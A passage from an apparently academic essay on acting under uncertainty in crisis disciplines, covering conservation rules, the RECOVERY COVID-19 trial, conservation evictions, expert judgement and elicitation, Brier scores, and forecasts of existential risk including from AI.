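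These effect sizes should be interpreted with caution. The average was 3.24 standard deviations, which would be extraordinary in medicine. Langhammer and colleagues had to estimate the standard deviations from the rates of change and the sample sizes, as they explain in *Supplementary Materials for The Positive Impact of Conservation Action*. The figures are more useful for ranking the actions than for predicting how many more birds a manager will see.

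The selection of studies also matters. Langhammer and colleagues included only papers in English, and half the studies came from western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They left out 85 trials with a starting value of zero, because a percentage change from zero is undefined. That could have excluded some clear successes, such as a species returning to an island where it had died out. Projects with enough money for careful monitoring may also be better run than others, and researchers may be slower to publish disappointing results. Statistical checks suggested little publication bias, but such checks are not very reliable when studies differ as much as these did.

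Simkins and colleagues (2025) looked at which animals had moved between categories on the Red List, the standard register of extinction risk. Almost all the species whose status had improved had received some conservation help, but about six times as many had become more threatened. Both findings are compatible with those of Langhammer and colleagues, because an action can work well where people take it and still reach too few places. Neither study could show whether the money might have done more good elsewhere, or how the people living in or near the protected areas fared.

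### Why some rules did better than others

The advice to remove invasive predators from islands has probably worked best. It rests on a simple causal claim, that rats and cats eat seabirds, and managers can see the result within a few breeding seasons. If seabird numbers don't recover, managers know they have missed some rats or misunderstood the problem.

The lower number in the 50/500 rule has also held up fairly well, although neither 50 nor 100 marks a sharp boundary. It was based on reasoning about inbreeding that came from well-tested genetics and decades of animal breeding. Diamond's preference for a single large reserve had a weaker basis because the theory he took it from did not imply it, as critics pointed out within a year. Agencies adopted it anyway and have been slow to learn of the evidence against it.

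How people use a rule matters as much as whether it is accurate. If managers treat 500 as a target and try to enlarge a population or bring in animals from elsewhere, they lose little if the right number is 300. But if they treat it as the minimum for receiving help, they may let a recoverable species die out. Similarly, preferring the larger of two forests will rarely lead a planner far wrong, but a planner who clears every patch below 100 hectares cannot restore them when ecologists revise the figure.

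## Does urgency justify lower standards?

When a patient or a species may not survive a delay, people can reasonably act on weaker evidence than they would normally want. Urgency does not also justify less careful studies, or skipping a vote or the consent of the people affected, though some researchers and officials conclude that it does. A doctor can give a dying patient an unproven drug and still want a proper trial of it, and a government can stop logging in an unsurveyed forest without evicting anyone who lives there.

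Acting early makes careful research more useful, because until somebody finds out whether a treatment works, a mistake affects everyone who receives it.

### The argument against pandemic exceptions

In April 2020 the philosopher Alex John London and the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman published *Against Pandemic Research Exceptionalism* in *Science*. Technology Networks' *Is Research Quality Being Compromised During the COVID-19 Pandemic?* quotes Kimmelman defining exceptionalism as "making exceptions to well-established standards of research design, ethics and reporting".

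London and Kimmelman argued that medical research exists to reduce uncertainty for people making decisions, even in a crisis. A badly designed trial does not reduce that uncertainty, and it uses up patients and staff that a better trial needs. Both are scarcer in a pandemic, so wasting them does more harm than usual.

*Back to WHAT?* (Solbakk, Bentzen and colleagues, 2020) summarises the conditions that London and Kimmelman set for a worthwhile trial. It should address an important gap in knowledge, have a rigorous design, follow an analysis plan registered in advance, and report its results promptly and in full. It should also have a realistic chance of enrolling enough patients while the answer still matters, so even a well-designed trial would fail if it finished after the epidemic.

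Their main example was hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug. Researchers in North America had already registered more than 18 trials of it for COVID-19. The trials tested nearly the same idea and were meant to enrol over 75,000 patients in total. Duplication also makes false positives more likely. If the drug did nothing, and each of 18 trials had a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by luck, the chance that at least one would show a benefit would be about 37 per cent.

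*COVID-19 Treatments* (Simmons, 2020) reports recommendations for funders and doctors. Funders should favour "master protocols", which test several treatments side by side under one plan. Doctors should join large trials instead of running small studies without control groups, and should avoid unproven treatments that might interfere with trial recruitment.

It is less clear that pandemic research was worse than ordinary research. *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics* counted 6,660 registered COVID-19 trials by November 2020, and noted that poor design is common at any time and that hardly anyone had compared pandemic trials with ordinary ones. Kimmelman told *Contagion* that he had expected the usual problems to grow, and was more surprised that people were willing to excuse them.

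### Hydroxychloroquine and the RECOVERY trial

The early evidence for treating COVID-19 with hydroxychloroquine was weak. Chloroquine, a close relative, acted against the virus in laboratory dishes. In March 2020 Philippe Gautret, Didier Raoult and colleagues in Marseille reported that the virus disappeared faster from the noses of patients who took hydroxychloroquine. They analysed only 36 patients and did not assign them at random. They also left out six treated patients, three of whom had gone into intensive care and one of whom had died. On 28 March the FDA authorised emergency use of the drug for hospital patients who could not join a trial. It withdrew the authorisation on 15 June.

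Bad research also misled people in the other direction. In May *The Lancet* published a study of the records of almost 100,000 patients, which suggested that hydroxychloroquine sharply raised the risk of death. Its authors retracted it on 4 June because of doubts about whether the data were genuine. By then the World Health Organization had temporarily suspended its own trial of the drug.

The RECOVERY trial, which the University of Oxford ran across 176 National Health Service organisations, began enrolling patients on 19 March. A doctor entered a patient's details on a website and excluded any treatment that the hospital lacked or that seemed clearly right or clearly wrong for that patient. The computer then randomly assigned the patient to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of the remaining treatments. Twice as many patients received usual care alone as received any one drug, and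 the same patients could serve as a comparison for several drugs.

Staff completed a single follow-up form, and the researchers took other information from existing health records. This made it easy for busy hospitals to take part, and about a tenth of all patients in British hospitals with COVID-19 joined. Roughly every two weeks, an independent committee examined the interim results, which the investigators did not see.

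Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020) reported the results for hydroxychloroquine, and Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) those for dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that reduces inflammation.

| Drug and patients | Died within 28 days on the drug | Died within 28 days on usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine, all patients | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| Dexamethasone, all patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |
| Dexamethasone, on a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
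| Dexamethasone, on oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| Dexamethasone, neither | 17.8% | 14.0% |

Chance could explain the extra deaths on hydroxychloroquine, but the result showed that any worthwhile benefit was very unlikely. The comparison needed 4,716 patients, about a sixteenth of the number that the North American trials had planned to enrol. Dexamethasone clearly helped patients on ventilators or oxygen. It may have harmed those who needed neither, although chance could explain that difference too.

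The investigators announced the dexamethasone result on 16 June, less than 100 days after first drafting the protocol, and British hospitals adopted the drug the same day. A small trial, with 100 patients in each group, would have had only about a 7 per cent chance of detecting the overall fall in deaths from 25.7 to 22.9 per cent.

The RECOVERY trial relaxed some standards. *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* notes that the trial had no placebo and no defined standard of care, and that everyone knew which treatment a patient was getting. These weaknesses matter less when the outcome is death, which does not depend on a doctor's opinion. RECOVERY kept random assignment and a large number of patients, which mattered much more.

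Solbakk and colleagues objected to the investigators announcing the dexamethasone result by press release, before peer review. A preliminary paper followed a month later. The early announcement seems justified, because the trial was large, the drug was familiar and many patients would have died during that month. Peer review had also failed to stop the *Lancet* study. But an early announcement can make a result harder to check. *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients* points out that six other steroid trials found no difference in deaths, that researchers stopped testing steroids after RECOVERY, and that the favourable combined analysis depended heavily on RECOVERY's data.

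### The case for treating at once

A doctor with a patient on a ventilator in April 2020 had good reasons to give dexamethasone without waiting for a trial. Many hospitals had no trial to offer, the drug was cheap, its side effects were familiar, and about four in ten such patients were dying without it. In some places, doctors gave steroids to as many as half their patients in the first six months of the pandemic, although many guidelines advised against it. Those doctors were probably right to give steroids to patients on ventilators, since the RECOVERY trial's results imply about one fewer death for every eight such patients treated.

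Random assignment also leads to avoidable deaths when a drug works, because some patients don't get it. If all the usual-care patients in RECOVERY who needed oxygen or a ventilator had received dexamethasone, roughly 190 fewer of them might have died.

But nobody could have made that calculation without the trial. Doctors who prescribed hydroxychloroquine could also argue that the drug was cheap and familiar and their patients were desperate, yet those patients gained nothing. Treating patients outside a trial is easiest to defend when no trial is open. When one is open, each patient treated outside it delays the answer for later patients, as happened with bone marrow transplants for breast cancer. Doctors in RECOVERY could also act on strong convictions, by keeping a patient out of a comparison if they were sure the drug was needed or dangerous.

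### Consent in an emergency

Emergencies can also change doctors' attitudes to consent. *Clinician-researcher’s perspectives on clinical research during the COVID19 pandemic* surveyed doctors who treat and study patients in outbreaks. They were much more comfortable giving an experimental drug before seeking consent if there was a pandemic than at other times.

International law is stricter. Solbakk and colleagues explain that the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids medical experiments without free consent, and that governments cannot suspend this rule even in a public emergency. The Covenant's drafters considered an exception for "the interest of community health" but rejected it because it might lead to abuse. RECOVERY obtained written consent from every patient, or from a legal representative if the patient was too ill. Its speed suggests that asking for consent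 need not delay a large trial for long.

Solbakk and colleagues also opposed "challenge trials", in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test vaccines quickly. They compared the arguments for these trials with those of Saul Krugman, who infected disabled children with hepatitis at the Willowbrook institution in New York and said they would have caught it anyway. They thought the only substantive difference was that Krugman used vulnerable people. That difference is very large, because children in an institution can't refuse as healthy adults can. Their better argument was that nobody yet knew the virus's long-term effects, so researchers could not properly tell volunteers what they were risking.

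### Crisis as an excuse

Patients can usually refuse to take part in a trial, but people who live where a government wants a dam or a park often cannot refuse it. In *Against Crisis Epistemology*, Whyte (2020) argues that people who harm Indigenous peoples have often excused the harm as a response to a crisis. He thinks this excuse relies on two assumptions.

One assumption is that the crisis is unprecedented, so there is little to learn from the past. Whyte's example is the claim that climate change has forced the United States to resettle Indigenous communities for the first time. The country had been removing Indigenous communities since at least the nineteenth century, and those communities had learned a good deal from it. The other assumption is that the crisis is urgent, so harm to some people is regrettable but acceptable. In the 1950s, a dam in Oregon flooded Celilo Falls, a major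 Indigenous fishery. Politicians were appealing to national security and the Cold War at the time, and one senator thanked "our Indian friends" for their "great donation".

Whyte does not deny that climate change is serious. He wants people to respond through relationships of care, consent and reciprocity, which he calls "kinship". He argues that groups with these relationships can act together without sacrificing anyone. He admits that the relationships take time to build and that ecosystems may deteriorate in the meantime.

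His cases show that people used crises to excuse harm, but not that they would have behaved better without them. The United States created Yellowstone National Park in 1872, long before anyone spoke of a biodiversity crisis, and still excluded Native people from it. Urgency is one excuse among several, but it deserves particular suspicion when those who declare the emergency will not bear the burden of the response. Cremer and Kemp have raised the same worry about research on global catastrophes.

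### People evicted for protected areas

Whyte's most serious conservation case is Mount Elgon in Uganda, where a Dutch foundation and the country's wildlife authority planted trees to offset emissions from power companies. He quotes a report by Victoria Tauli-Corpuz and Aqqaluk Lynge, which says the authority violently evicted the Benet people after the area became a national park in 1993. Some moved into caves and mosques. The report also says rangers killed more than 50 people in 2004.

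Nobody knows how many people conservation has displaced worldwide. Geisler and de Sousa (2001) put the figure for Africa at between 900,000 and 14.4 million. The range is wide because they had to guess how many people had lived on land that governments later protected. In *Eviction for Conservation*, Brockington and Igoe (2006) collected nearly 250 reports and judged the quality of the literature to be poor. Most of the reports appeared after 1990, but most of the protected areas they covered dated from before 1980. Conservation biology hardly existed when governments created most of these parks, so the evictions were not simply a result of it.

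Some of the disagreement is over what counts as displacement. Michael Cernea and Kai Schmidt-Soltau estimated in 2006 that 12 parks in central Africa had displaced about 120,000 people, counting those who lost access to land or forest as well as those who lost their homes. Curran and colleagues (2009), several of whom worked for conservation organisations, replied that there was little evidence of physical eviction from most of these parks. Both sides could be partly right, since a family can keep its house but lose its living because it can no longer hunt or farm.

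Conservationists also reply that parks can keep out loggers and miners who would have driven people away too, and that some resettlement has gone well. Karanth (2007) surveyed households that had moved out of the Bhadra sanctuary in southern India and found that most were satisfied with their new lives. These are reasonable points about particular parks, but they don't justify moving people by force. The practical case for forced removal is also weak. Schuster and colleagues (2019) compared land in Australia, Brazil and Canada and found at least as many vertebrate species on Indigenous-managed land as in protected areas.

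### Can a crisis last for forty years?

Emergency measures are easier to accept when the emergency will end. In the editorial "Retiring Cassandra" (2003), named after the prophet in Greek myth whose accurate warnings nobody believed, Kent Redford and M. A. Sanjayan questioned whether conservation should keep presenting itself as a crisis discipline. Both worked for large conservation organisations. They worried that people stop listening to constant warnings, and wanted conservationists to offer a future worth working for.

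Research on alarming messages has found mixed effects. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) pooled 127 papers on messages meant to frighten people, mostly about health, and found that they generally changed attitudes and behaviour. They worked better when they included advice on what to do. In a 2024 experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues found that gloomy messages about climate change made people more willing to share information about it but reduced the effort they put into a tedious task that funded tree planting. Both studies looked mainly at short-term responses, so they can't show what happens when people hear warnings for decades.

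*In the Climate Emergency, Conservation Must Become Survival Ecology* (Gardner and Bullock, 2021) argues that conservation has not been urgent enough. Because climate change has made it impossible to save every species, Gardner and Bullock argue, the field should aim to keep the planet habitable for people and other life. They note that the world spends about 24 billion dollars a year on protected areas, roughly the size of the beard-grooming industry, and conclude that presenting conservation as a kindness to other species has left it at the margins of politics.

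Gardner and Bullock propose moving species on a massive scale, and perhaps establishing whole ecosystems in new places. They admit that biologists often lack the knowledge to predict the results, but argue that someone in a burning building has no choice but to leap. The comparison is misleading because conservationists can usually try a move on a small scale first. Gardner and Bullock themselves ask for more research and a regulatory framework, which someone in a fire would not have time for.

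Gardner and Bullock also want scientists to take part in non-violent civil disobedience. This departs from ordinary politics, but protesters who accept arrest bear much of the harm themselves, unlike officials who evict villagers. The evidence that it would work is limited. Gardner and Bullock cite Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who found that non-violent campaigns had succeeded more often than violent ones. But those campaigns mostly aimed to overthrow governments or end occupations, and the study did not compare non-violent protest with lobbying. Recent climate protests made the environment a bigger concern for British voters, but Gardner and Bullock concede that biodiversity got much less of the attention.

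### Safeguards and what they cost in time

Building a trial into emergency treatment adds little delay at the start. The RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patients within about ten days of the first draft of its protocol. Patients who joined could get a possible treatment immediately, while everyone else waited about three months for a recommendation. Hospitals could shorten the wait by agreeing on a protocol before the next epidemic. The nearest equivalent in conservation, adaptive management, usually takes longer and is seldom possible for the rarest species.

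Setting an expiry date for an emergency measure doesn't delay its start. Most of the emergency powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 were set to expire after two years, and Parliament had to vote every six months on whether to keep them. The drawback is that officials have to make their case again later and may lose a measure that still works. An expiry date is little use for an irreversible action, such as flooding a valley, so such actions need more agreement beforehand.

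The time needed for consent varies most. A patient may need an hour with a doctor. Ethics committees can save days by meeting online, as *Adapting research ethics for global health crises* reports they did during the pandemic. A community deciding whether to give up land may need years, and it may refuse. A government worried about a forest can halt logging for two years and let the people who live there stay while it negotiates with them. If they haven't agreed by then, the government will have to extend the halt or let logging resume.

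## How can reliable experts be recognised when outcomes are slow or rare?

A government that halts logging for two years still needs advice on what to do next, and it usually has to choose advisers before anyone can tell whether their earlier advice was good. Doctors testing leukaemia drugs could compare results within a few years, but someone who advises on a nature reserve may never learn whether the advice worked. Soulé thought people in a crisis discipline have to rely partly on intuition, so governments need some way to tell whose intuition to trust.

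In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when professional intuition deserves trust. They had expected to disagree. Klein admired the skill of the fire commanders he had studied, who usually thought of one plan, ran through it in their heads and acted on it. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, including his own. As a young man he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he remained just as confident in his judgement.

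Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable clues about what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions, and some could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. People's confidence in a hunch is a poor guide to its reliability, because they can't tell whether the hunch comes from skill.

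Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so his hunches came true because he was infecting the patients himself.

### A surgeon, a reserve planner and a forecaster of extinction

A surgeon trying to stop bleeding meets both conditions. Human bodies are much alike, the surgeon can see whether the bleeding stops, and a busy surgeon gets plenty of practice. But the same surgeon may have no special insight into whether a more extensive operation will help patients live longer, as Halsted's followers showed. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise", meaning skill at some parts of a job but not others. They think it is the rule in most professions, and that professionals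 and observers alike have trouble seeing where the skill ends.

Reserve planners work in a fairly regular environment, since small, isolated populations tend to die out, but they get little practice and slow feedback. A planner may help to set a dozen boundaries in a career, and species can take decades to disappear. The feedback can also mislead, because governments often put parks on steep or remote land that nobody wants to clear. If the forest there survives, a planner may conclude that the park protected it, and learn nothing about how to protect a forest that loggers want.

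Nobody has ever had feedback on a forecast of human extinction, and nobody would survive to learn from a correct one. The environment is probably also too irregular for experts to develop reliable intuitions. Kahneman and Klein cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasts, in which experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. Some causes of extinction are more predictable, such as a large asteroid impact, but astronomers estimate its chance by calculating from the orbits and sizes of known asteroids, not by intuition. The danger from wars, engineered diseases or AI is harder to predict because it depends much more on what people decide to do.

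Soulé was probably right that conservation biologists can't avoid using intuition, but that doesn't make it reliable. The guess in his Irian Jaya example turned out well partly because biologists had surveyed other isolated parts of New Guinea and found species that live nowhere else. A biologist who guesses how many animals an unstudied species needs to survive has much less evidence, but may feel just as certain.

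When the available clues are only weakly predictive, a simple formula often predicts better than a person, mainly because it treats similar cases alike. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology. Formulas predicted better than professionals in 63 of them, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. But a formula needs many similar cases with known outcomes, which reserve planners seldom have and extinction forecasters don't have at all.

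### Does reputation predict accuracy?

Officials who can't check an adviser's results usually go by qualifications, experience and what colleagues think. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether these are good guides. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 people from fields including medicine, epidemiology, ecology and conservation biology. Participants ranged from near-beginners to people with decades of experience and more than 200 publications.

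Participants briefly described their backgrounds, then privately rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected themselves and one another to do. Next, they answered five to ten factual questions from their own field. The answers already existed, for example in unpublished experimental results, but the participants hadn't seen them.

Workshop participants agreed closely about who the best experts were. In each workshop, people's ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at 0.68 to 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking and spacing. This was true even in workshops where most participants were strangers who had heard one another speak for about a minute. Ratings also rose with years of experience.

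But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. After discussion, the correlation between a person's status and the size of their errors ranged from −0.47 to 0.12 across the workshops. A negative correlation means that more respected people tended to make smaller errors. None of the six correlations was statistically significant.

Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected. Five of the six correlations were negative, and their average, with larger workshops given more weight, is about −0.18, so there may be a weak link between reputation and accuracy. Even if the link is real, reputation would account for only about 3 per cent of the variation in accuracy, too little to help much in choosing an adviser.

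The questions also tested only part of what experts do. Someone who is mediocre at estimating quantities may be excellent at noticing that a study is badly designed or that officials are asking the wrong question. Since the organisers had invited everyone for their relevant training or experience, the result doesn't show that a random member of the public would have done as well. Experience, which Collins and Evans proposed as the test for contributory expertise, may still be a good reason to invite someone, even though it didn't predict who among those invited would be most accurate.

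Other studies suggest that some credentials matter for some tasks. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* tested 76 people on questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Their title, age and type of employer made no clear difference, but those who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better at judging their own uncertainty. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, health workers looked for skin damage caused by moisture around wounds. Those with a relevant formal qualification were right 85 per cent of the time. Qualification and self-confidence predicted accuracy, but years of work did not. The result for self-confidence is in slight tension with Kahneman and Klein, although they said only that confidence is unreliable, not that it is always useless.

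### How to question a group of experts

If officials can't pick out the best expert in advance, they can ask several and combine the answers through a fixed procedure called structured expert elicitation. Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) describes a version called the IDEA protocol, after its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. A diverse group of experts first studies the questions and makes private estimates. The experts then compare their answers and discuss the differences with a facilitator. Each makes a second private estimate, and the organisers average these.

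Experts state the lowest and highest plausible values, their best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. Asking for the extremes first makes people less likely to settle on one figure and then defend it. Some experts give a range they are 60 per cent sure of and others give one they are 90 per cent sure of, so the organisers convert all the ranges to the same confidence level, often 80 per cent, before comparing them.

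Suppose four ecologists estimate how many of 100 captive-bred birds will be alive a year after release.

| | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ecologist A | 20 | 25 |
| Ecologist B | 35 | 35 |
| Ecologist C | 40 | 40 |
| Ecologist D | 85 | 48 |
| Group average | 45 | 37 |

In the discussion, D learns that the question is about survival after a year, not after a month, and A learns that the keepers now train the birds to avoid predators. A year later, 33 birds are alive. The group's error has fallen from 12 birds to 4. B was closer still, but nobody could have known beforehand to rely on B.

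Averaging estimates works because some people guess too high and others too low. The error of the average estimate is never larger than the average error of the individual estimates. Averaging helps much less when everyone makes the same mistake, for example because they have all read the same optimistic paper. That is the main reason to recruit people with different backgrounds and to collect their estimates privately before a senior member of the group speaks.

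In all six of Burgman's workshops, people's answers were more accurate on average in the second round. The group average after discussion was usually about as good as the estimate of the most highly regarded person, and often much better. There was no comparison group that answered twice without seeing other people's estimates, so part of the improvement could come from having another try. The reef study, which asked about events that had not yet happened, also found that pooled estimates were nearly always more accurate than individual ones.

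Burgman and colleagues suggest testing experts before relying on them, with questions like those they will have to answer. They expected some reluctance, but only one of their 124 participants refused to share estimates. Such a test would work reasonably well for a biologist who estimates survival rates, but it is harder to write one for someone who estimates the chance that a species will disappear in the next century.

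### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities roughly match how often events happen. About 70 per cent of the events they give a 70 per cent chance should happen, and their 80 per cent ranges should contain the true value about 80 per cent of the time. If those ranges contain it only half the time, they are too narrow and the forecaster is overconfident.

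Calibration isn't enough by itself. If it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling wet days from dry ones. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

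*N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25. Suppose a forecaster makes four predictions.

| Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| 30% | No | 0.09 |
| 20% | Yes | 0.64 |

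The squared differences add up to 0.83, so the Brier score is 0.83/4, or about 0.21. That is only slightly better than forecasting 50 per cent each time, because one confident mistake outweighed three fairly good forecasts. Four forecasts are far too few to judge anybody, since one lucky or unlucky result can change the score so much.

The score is even less informative about a single rare event. Suppose one person puts the chance of human extinction this century at 1 per cent and another at 6 per cent. If people are still here in 2100, the first will score 0.0001 and the second 0.0036. The first gets the better score, but survival was by far the most likely result even if 6 per cent was right. To tell which forecast was right, we would need to observe something like a hundred separate worlds. Humans would die out in about one of them if the chance was 1 per cent, and in about six if it was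 6 per cent.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve estimates of such risks by having two kinds of expert debate each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk. The other 89 participants were "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions about the next year or two. Tetlock, whose earlier study had raised doubts about political experts' forecasts, was one of the researchers.

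Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, where they discussed one another's forecasts and set out the best arguments for high, middle and low estimates. The institute paid participants for persuading others. It could not pay them for accurate forecasts about 2100, so it also rewarded them for predicting what other participants would forecast.

A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant the world population falling below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined. The last row shows the forecasts for AI alone, where the two groups differed most.

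| Median probability by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The organisers hoped the groups would learn from each other, as Burgman's participants had, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. They think this would be puzzling if people were weighing evidence carefully, but less so if people seek support for their existing beliefs when there is little risk of being proved wrong. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried the others were.

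That explanation seems plausible, but it applies to both sides, since the superforecasters didn't change their minds either. The format may also have contributed. Some participants later complained that they had to argue through written comments with mostly anonymous teammates. In the workshops, people could clear up a misunderstanding in minutes, which probably accounts for much of their improvement.

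The specialists may also have represented their fields poorly. The institute recruited some of them through organisations that work on existential risk, whose staff presumably consider it important. About 42 per cent of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes such risks very seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, warns that its 14 biological specialists were not a representative sample. Only seven of them completed the final survey, and their median estimate of the extinction risk from disease was about 1 per cent, more than 80 times the superforecasters' figure. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar answers about particular dangers, such as laboratory leaks and biological weapons, so one or both may not have connected their overall estimate to the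 ways a disaster could happen.

How researchers phrase a question can affect the answer more than whom they ask. In a separate public survey, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds and given different examples. An employee of the institute thought that specialists and superforecasters would be less easily swayed. This is likely, but nobody tested it in the tournament.

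The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller discussion about AI, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. It reports that the worried group gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group 0.12 per cent. Participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, which gave them a chance to learn something well before 2100.

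### How the near-term forecasts turned out

The tournament also included questions about the next few years. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 of 172 questions to be resolved. Specialists in the relevant field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individuals in both groups did no better than someone would by simply predicting no change, or by predicting that the current trend would continue. Kahneman and Klein would expect this where useful clues are weak.

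As in the workshops, combining forecasts helped. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but it was no better than extending the trend.

Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Specialists had given this an 8.6 per cent chance of happening by then, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Their Brier scores for this forecast are about 0.84 and 0.95, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Across this and three other tests of AI, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

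Specialists seem to have expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the real figure was 0.01 million. Specialists were also less accurate about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. These results are a reason to be careful about concluding that the specialists understood AI better and that governments should therefore prefer their estimates of its dangers.

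The institute has since set up a longer-running panel of AI experts. In a 2026 report on the panel's views of the future of AI research, the institute said recent test results suggested that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume slow progress, but it is weaker evidence about extinction, because a more capable system would not necessarily kill everybody, and the forecasters also disagreed about whether it would.

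### From short questions to unprecedented events

The tournament gave officials no way to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. Accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest. Even a strong correlation would not have settled whom to trust, because skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to long-term questions.

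Many of the near-term questions concerned things that change slowly or rarely happen, so someone who always predicted no change would have done well. Similarly, a forecaster who predicts each year that humanity will survive will be right every year before an extinction. Such a record reflects how rare disasters are, and is not evidence that the forecaster could recognise one coming. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find short-term events that indicate long-term outcomes.

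Track records still have some value. Good forecasters tend to look up how often similar things have happened, notice when their probabilities contradict one another and change their minds in small steps. Those habits should help with long-term questions too, though nobody knows how much. A forecast about the distant future also contains claims about the near future. If someone's case for extinction by 2050 depends on a certain kind of AI existing by 2030, people can check in 2030 whether it exists. The institute plans to compare forecasters' short-term accuracy with their results in 2030 and 2050, which will show whether skill lasts over a few decades, but not whether it extends to events that have never happened.

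### Should governments use extinction probabilities?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They considered three ways to make such an estimate. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, but there are no records of similar extinctions. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids using a well-tested theory, but nobody has such a theory of AI and society. The third way is personal judgement, but no one can show that a person's judgement about such events is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing a guess as a number makes it look like a measurement. They also object to governments restricting people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

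The usual reply is that governments rely on probabilities even when they refuse to state them. A government that adopts or rejects a measure acts as if it had judged whether the threat is likely enough to justify action. If officials state their estimate, others can at least challenge it.

The reply is correct, but a decision implies only that the probability is on one side of the threshold. Suppose a measure is worth taking if the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 is above 0.1 per cent. Both groups' medians in the tournament are higher, so a government that accepts either can go ahead without deciding which group to trust. If the threshold is 1 per cent, the specialists' median supports the measure and the superforecasters' does not. The decision then depends on which group is right. Nobody has been able to establish that, and in this case I think Narayanan and Kapoor's objection succeeds.

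Using a huge value for the loss doesn't solve this. If the loss includes everyone who might live in the next million years, the probability threshold for acting becomes so low that almost any estimate of the threat would justify almost any measure. The case for acting then depends on how effective the measure is and what other harm it might do, and officials may know as little about those as about the threat.

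Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have governments choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, such as making society better able to withstand shocks. Conservation planners use similar robust methods when they can't agree on a probability. The tournament offers some support for this approach, because people who disagreed about a risk sometimes agreed about what to do. When the institute asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among different risks, each gave the largest share to AI, although their median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed by a factor of about eight.

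## Does catastrophic-risk research fit the description?

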